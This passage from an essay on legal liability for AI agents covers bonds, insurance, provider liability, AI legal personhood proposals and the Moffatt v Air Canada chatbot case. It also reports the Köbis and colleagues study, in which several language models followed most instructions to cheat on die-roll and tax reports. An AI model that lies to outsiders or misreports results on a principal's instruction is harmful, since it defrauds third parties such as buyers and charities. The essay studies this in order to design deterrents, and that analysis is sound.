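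A *bond* is money set aside in advance to pay for harm. A £200 bond for each agent would restore the right incentive if whoever posted it controlled how careful the agent was and got back whatever was left. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of activities they should be able to pursue. A user might easily afford the £6 average loss from a careful agent but not a £200 deposit. Separate bonds for 10 million agents would also tie up £2 billion, and each would need topping up after a claim. A provider could cover all its agents with one much smaller fund, because the agents are unlikely to all cause losses at once.

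| Arrangement | Whose care it could improve | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent liable up to its own assets | Whoever refills the fund, and perhaps the agent | Whoever supplied the fund, then the injured outsider |
| User vicariously liable | The user, in choosing, instructing and limiting the agent | The user |
| Deploying firm vicariously liable | The firm, in testing and supervising the agent | The firm, and its customers through higher prices |
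| Provider liable | The provider, in training the agent and building checks | The provider, and users through higher fees |
| Compulsory insurance | The insured party, if the premium depends on care | Whoever buys the policy |
| Bond for each agent | Whoever posted the bond | Whoever posted it, up to its value |

For a ready-made consumer agent, holding the provider liable looks best, with compulsory insurance for providers that couldn't pay damages. A firm that builds its own agent from someone else's model should bear more of the loss itself.

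### Proposals for legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties of its own, such as a human being or a company. Kolt describes Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) as the seminal article on whether an AI system could be a legal person. Solum considered whether an AI system could serve as a trustee and manage property for someone else. One objection was that it could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and Solum replied that it could be insured.

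In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making some robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for damage. Two years later, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended holding existing people and companies liable instead, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes. The EU has since withdrawn both the electronic personhood proposal and a planned directive on AI liability, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

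Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that new legislation might be unnecessary. American law lets the owners of a limited liability company write their own operating agreement, and he thought the agreement could give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

Katherine Forrest points out that American law has repeatedly changed its idea of a person, even extending it to corporations. She thinks that as AI systems approach or exceed human abilities, courts should consider what legal status these systems deserve instead of ruling out any such status in advance.

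A more practical argument for giving AI systems legal status is that an injured party may have nobody else to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes owners who take the profits from an AI system but deny controlling its decisions, and "orphan" systems that keep running after the person responsible disappears. A default legal status would let the injured party sue the system itself. Laws like California's can deal with some owners who blame the machine, but they don't help when the owner has vanished.

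Opponents worry that owners would use personhood to avoid paying. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that personhood could protect companies, weaken their incentive to make AI safe and leave victims with "assetless AI defendants". It accepts that compulsory insurance or human oversight might prevent this, but only with substantial changes to the law. *Operational Agency* adds that nobody can jail an AI system. *Toward Web 4.0* describes Baeyaert's compromise, which is to recognise AI systems for limited purposes in particular fields while people remain ultimately liable.

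*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that no AI system has legal personhood yet, and treats *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) as a direct refusal to move toward it. In that case, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

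Much depends on whether an AI system's liability would replace human liability or add to it. Had Air Canada's argument succeeded, the passenger would have been left with a claim against a chatbot that owned nothing. Arbel and colleagues would keep people liable for their own negligence and let courts hold owners liable if they underfund an A-corp. That is a much better proposal, but most of its benefits come from identifying the owners and ensuring there is money to pay claims. A register and compulsory insurance could achieve both without making the AI system a legal person. Even if the system were an orphan, a bond held by a bank would compensate the victim just as well.

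### An agent that obeys perfectly

An AI agent can also harm an outsider by doing exactly what its principal wants. Suppose the woman selling her car knows that a gearbox fault lowers its value by $2,000, and tells her agent to say the gearbox is sound. The agent obeys, and the buyer overpays by $2,000. The agency cost is zero, because a perfectly faithful agent would have done the same.

A human agent might refuse an instruction to cheat, partly because the law generally holds agents personally liable for their own fraud even when they are working for someone else. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people ask machines to cheat and whether the machines comply, using 13 experiments in four main studies.

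In the first study, 597 participants each saw ten private die rolls and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
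| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were least honest when they could set a goal without spelling out the lie. In a second study, 801 participants were free to report the rolls themselves, and the roughly half who delegated behaved very similarly. Some people who turned the dial to profit may not have thought of this as a request to lie, which is part of the danger. A seller who would never write an instruction to hide a gearbox fault might still write "get the best price you can".

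In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. They were no more likely to ask the AI agents to cheat than the human ones, but the AI agents complied far more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 followed 79 per cent. Across this study and a later one on tax, human agents followed about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, although refusing cost them money.

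Cheating had a clearer victim in the tax study. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. They intended AI agents to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85.0 per cent. The AI agents followed about 60 per cent of the requests for full cheating, which was less than in the die-roll study but more than human agents did.

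Adding a warning to the models' instructions usually reduced cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting the result, placed at the end of the user's request, worked best. General reminders about fairness worked less well, though they are easier to use across many tasks. These models are old, and the die-roll task involved only a few cents, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent selling a car. Still, the results show that an AI agent's obedience can remove a safeguard that human agents sometimes provide.

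Loyalty determines whose interests an agent should pursue, but not how it may treat other people while pursuing them. The seller's agent can keep her $12,000 minimum secret, because the buyer has no right to know it. But the agent should not tell him that a faulty gearbox is sound, no matter how much she would gain.

If the seller ordered the lie, she should clearly compensate the buyer. If she asked only for the best price and the agent invented the claim, vicarious liability would still take away her gain and give her a reason to forbid lying. The provider could forbid lying for every user at once, but competition may discourage this. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who chose between agents based on the agents' past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The buyer isn't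 the provider's customer, so the provider loses no sales by treating him badly.

Ordinary compensation may not be enough to deter the lie. If only one buyer in four can prove it and recover the $2,000, lying costs the seller $500 on average and leaves her $1,500 better off. Damages would have to be $8,000 to remove the profit. But Köbis and colleagues point out that AI agents may leave more evidence than human ones. If every buyer could use the agent's messages to prove what it had told him, damages of $2,000 would be enough.
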